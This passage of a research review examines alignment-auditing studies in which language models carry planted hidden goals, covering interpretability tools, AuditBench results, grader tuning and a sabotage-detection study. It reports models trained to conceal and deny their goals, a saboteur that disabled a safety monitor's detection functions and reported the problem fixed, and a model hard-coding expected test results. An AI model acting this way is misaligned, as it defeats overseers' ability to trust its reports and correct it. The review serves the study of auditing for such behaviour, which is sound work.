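| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable benefit |
| First stage only, including the synthetic documents | No benefit, as search alone did well | No reliable benefit |
| Both stages | Success rose | No reliable benefit |

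Investigators that could search only the first stage of the training data did better than those that could search all of it. Sonnet seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so it mostly searched their data when it could. When limited to the first stage, it soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents, which made the NLA almost a distraction.

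Two aspects of the setup favoured the NLA. First, the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found features for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing a real model for an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned from the Oxford documents. An activation may sometimes have cued it to recall them from its own weights. That would still give an auditor true information about what the target had learned, but it would be weaker evidence that the idea was active when the target wrote the recipe.

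A success rate of 15 per cent is useful to someone who can follow up every lead, but it makes a clean result nearly worthless as reassurance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an investigator finds such goals 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one investigation that finds nothing, the chance is still:

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

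Ten clean investigations would lower it to about 2 per cent if their failures were independent, but they wouldn't lower it at all for a kind of goal that the investigator always misses.

### A grader tuned on 22 reports

Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each investigation had succeeded by grading its final report against a rubric. A report passed if it established that the target model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding the relevant training data, or citing internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as an example of that phenomenon.

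Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the rubric from the 2025 agents and found that it gave too little credit to internal evidence, so they added a clause. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus agreed with them. They then made no further changes to the rubric and applied it to all the reports.

This was a sensible way to write a rubric, but the final agreement isn't an independent check, just as it isn't when a developer rewrites a judge's prompt to fit the human labels. An untuned grader that gets one report in ten wrong would match people on all 22 only about 10 per cent of the time, but after tuning we would expect a match whatever the grader's error rate on new reports.

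Even a perfect match on 22 fresh reports would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 13 per cent, which is as large as the success rate in question. The success rate without the NLA is low enough that the grader can't have wrongly passed more than 3 per cent of those reports. But that limit may not hold for reports based on the NLA, because they contain a kind of evidence that the others lack, and the new clause gives credit for it. People would therefore need to grade a fresh sample from each condition without knowing which tools the investigator had used.

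The definition of success is also narrower than it sounds, because finding the Oxford documents shows what the model learned from, but not that this drives its behaviour. One could test how much this matters by including a second model that saw the same documents but never learned to act on them. A good investigator should reach a different conclusion about that model.

### Fifty-six models with other hidden behaviours

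Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in some models through synthetic documents that described it, and in others through conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

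Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden goal. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so the success rates are higher than they would be with a single guess.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
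| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Starting the target's answers for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't look inside the target. Without the helper model to write varied prompts, they were no better than chat, partly because Haiku barely used them. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

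Tools that read activations helped in some cases. One set of models was sceptical about AI regulation only when specific laws came up. Haiku found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the format of programming competitions, but Haiku didn't see what they meant and asked general questions about puzzles.

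Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without the investigator reaching the right conclusion. The gap makes it harder to interpret the finding that SAEs didn't reliably help with the reward-model game, because a more skilled investigator might get more out of the same features. AuditBench tested no human investigators, so it doesn't show whether people have the same trouble.

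### People working with agents

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an agent alone with a person using an agent. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem as fixed.

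An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary for each model. The summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs among the five models. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to go through the results and classified all five correctly. Someone guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew that three were saboteurs.

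He succeeded by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid this. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08. Some of the person's advantage might therefore disappear if the agent listed the most worrying transcripts separately.

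The study had only one auditor, and nobody tried the task without the agent. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. But the study included two harmless models, which most auditing games leave out. When every target has something to hide, an investigator is not penalised for suspecting all of them. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

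| Task | Investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model goal, 2025 | Teams of people | 3 of 4 succeeded |
| Reward-model goal, 2025 | One agent | 13% |
| Reward-model goal, 2025 | Many agents, findings combined | 42% |
| Reward-model goal, 2026 | One agent with an NLA, no training data | 12–15% |
| Open sabotage, 2026 | One agent | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| Open sabotage, 2026 | One person using an agent's transcripts | All 5 models classified correctly |

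A larger study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), suggests that working with agents also has drawbacks. Its 71 auditors looked for failures in shopping assistants. With AI help, their attacks succeeded more often and they explored more widely, but they also relied more on AI-written assessments and reports. The shopping assistants had no planted goals, so the study can't show whether the auditors' conclusions became more accurate. If people mostly accept an agent's assessment, they give little protection against its mistakes. Bowman's contribution was valuable because he went back to the transcripts and overruled the summaries.

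### Are planted goals unrealistically easy to find?

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours planted by researchers may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. A planted goal might be easier to find, and the model might also represent it differently.

AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on documents or on demonstrations, and its results support the first worry. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents, but left it at about 34 per cent on those trained on demonstrations. Plain-text continuation with a helper found over 80 per cent of the behaviours that came from documents, probably in part because the model was writing the kind of text it had been trained on. On models trained on demonstrations,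 with the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

The reward-model game is relatively easy in this respect. Its documents give the goal a name, a list of symptoms and a source, so an investigator can search for a specific phrase and an NLA can produce it. A goal that grew out of thousands of slightly mistaken rewards might never have appeared in any document. Anthropic similarly notes that there may be no particular training data responsible for a real problem.

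On the second worry, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A goal that developed gradually might be spread more widely across them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may hold some information, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor, in a form that the model can't express in words, so a verbalizer could miss it.

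Defenders of planted goals can reasonably reply that exploiting a reward model's mistakes is a known problem in real systems, and that the replica's behaviour on biases left out of DPO suggests it learned something more general than a list of habits. Planted goals can also be harder to find in one way, because researchers train these models specifically to deny them, while a habit picked up by accident may come with no such training. For instance, the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian displayed the problem openly.

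The games are still useful despite this objection, but it limits what their results can support. The success rate on planted goals doesn't estimate how many real ones an audit would find. We also can't assume that rankings of tools carry over, since several tools that helped with document-trained models made things worse elsewhere. An investigator's failure is often more informative than a success, because a method that can't find a goal described in thousands of documents is unlikely to find one that no document describes.

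Problems that arose by accident could provide a more realistic test once someone has traced their cause. Anthropic could give the early Opus checkpoint to investigators who don't know about the badly translated training data and see whether they find the cause. The test would still include only problems that somebody had already solved.
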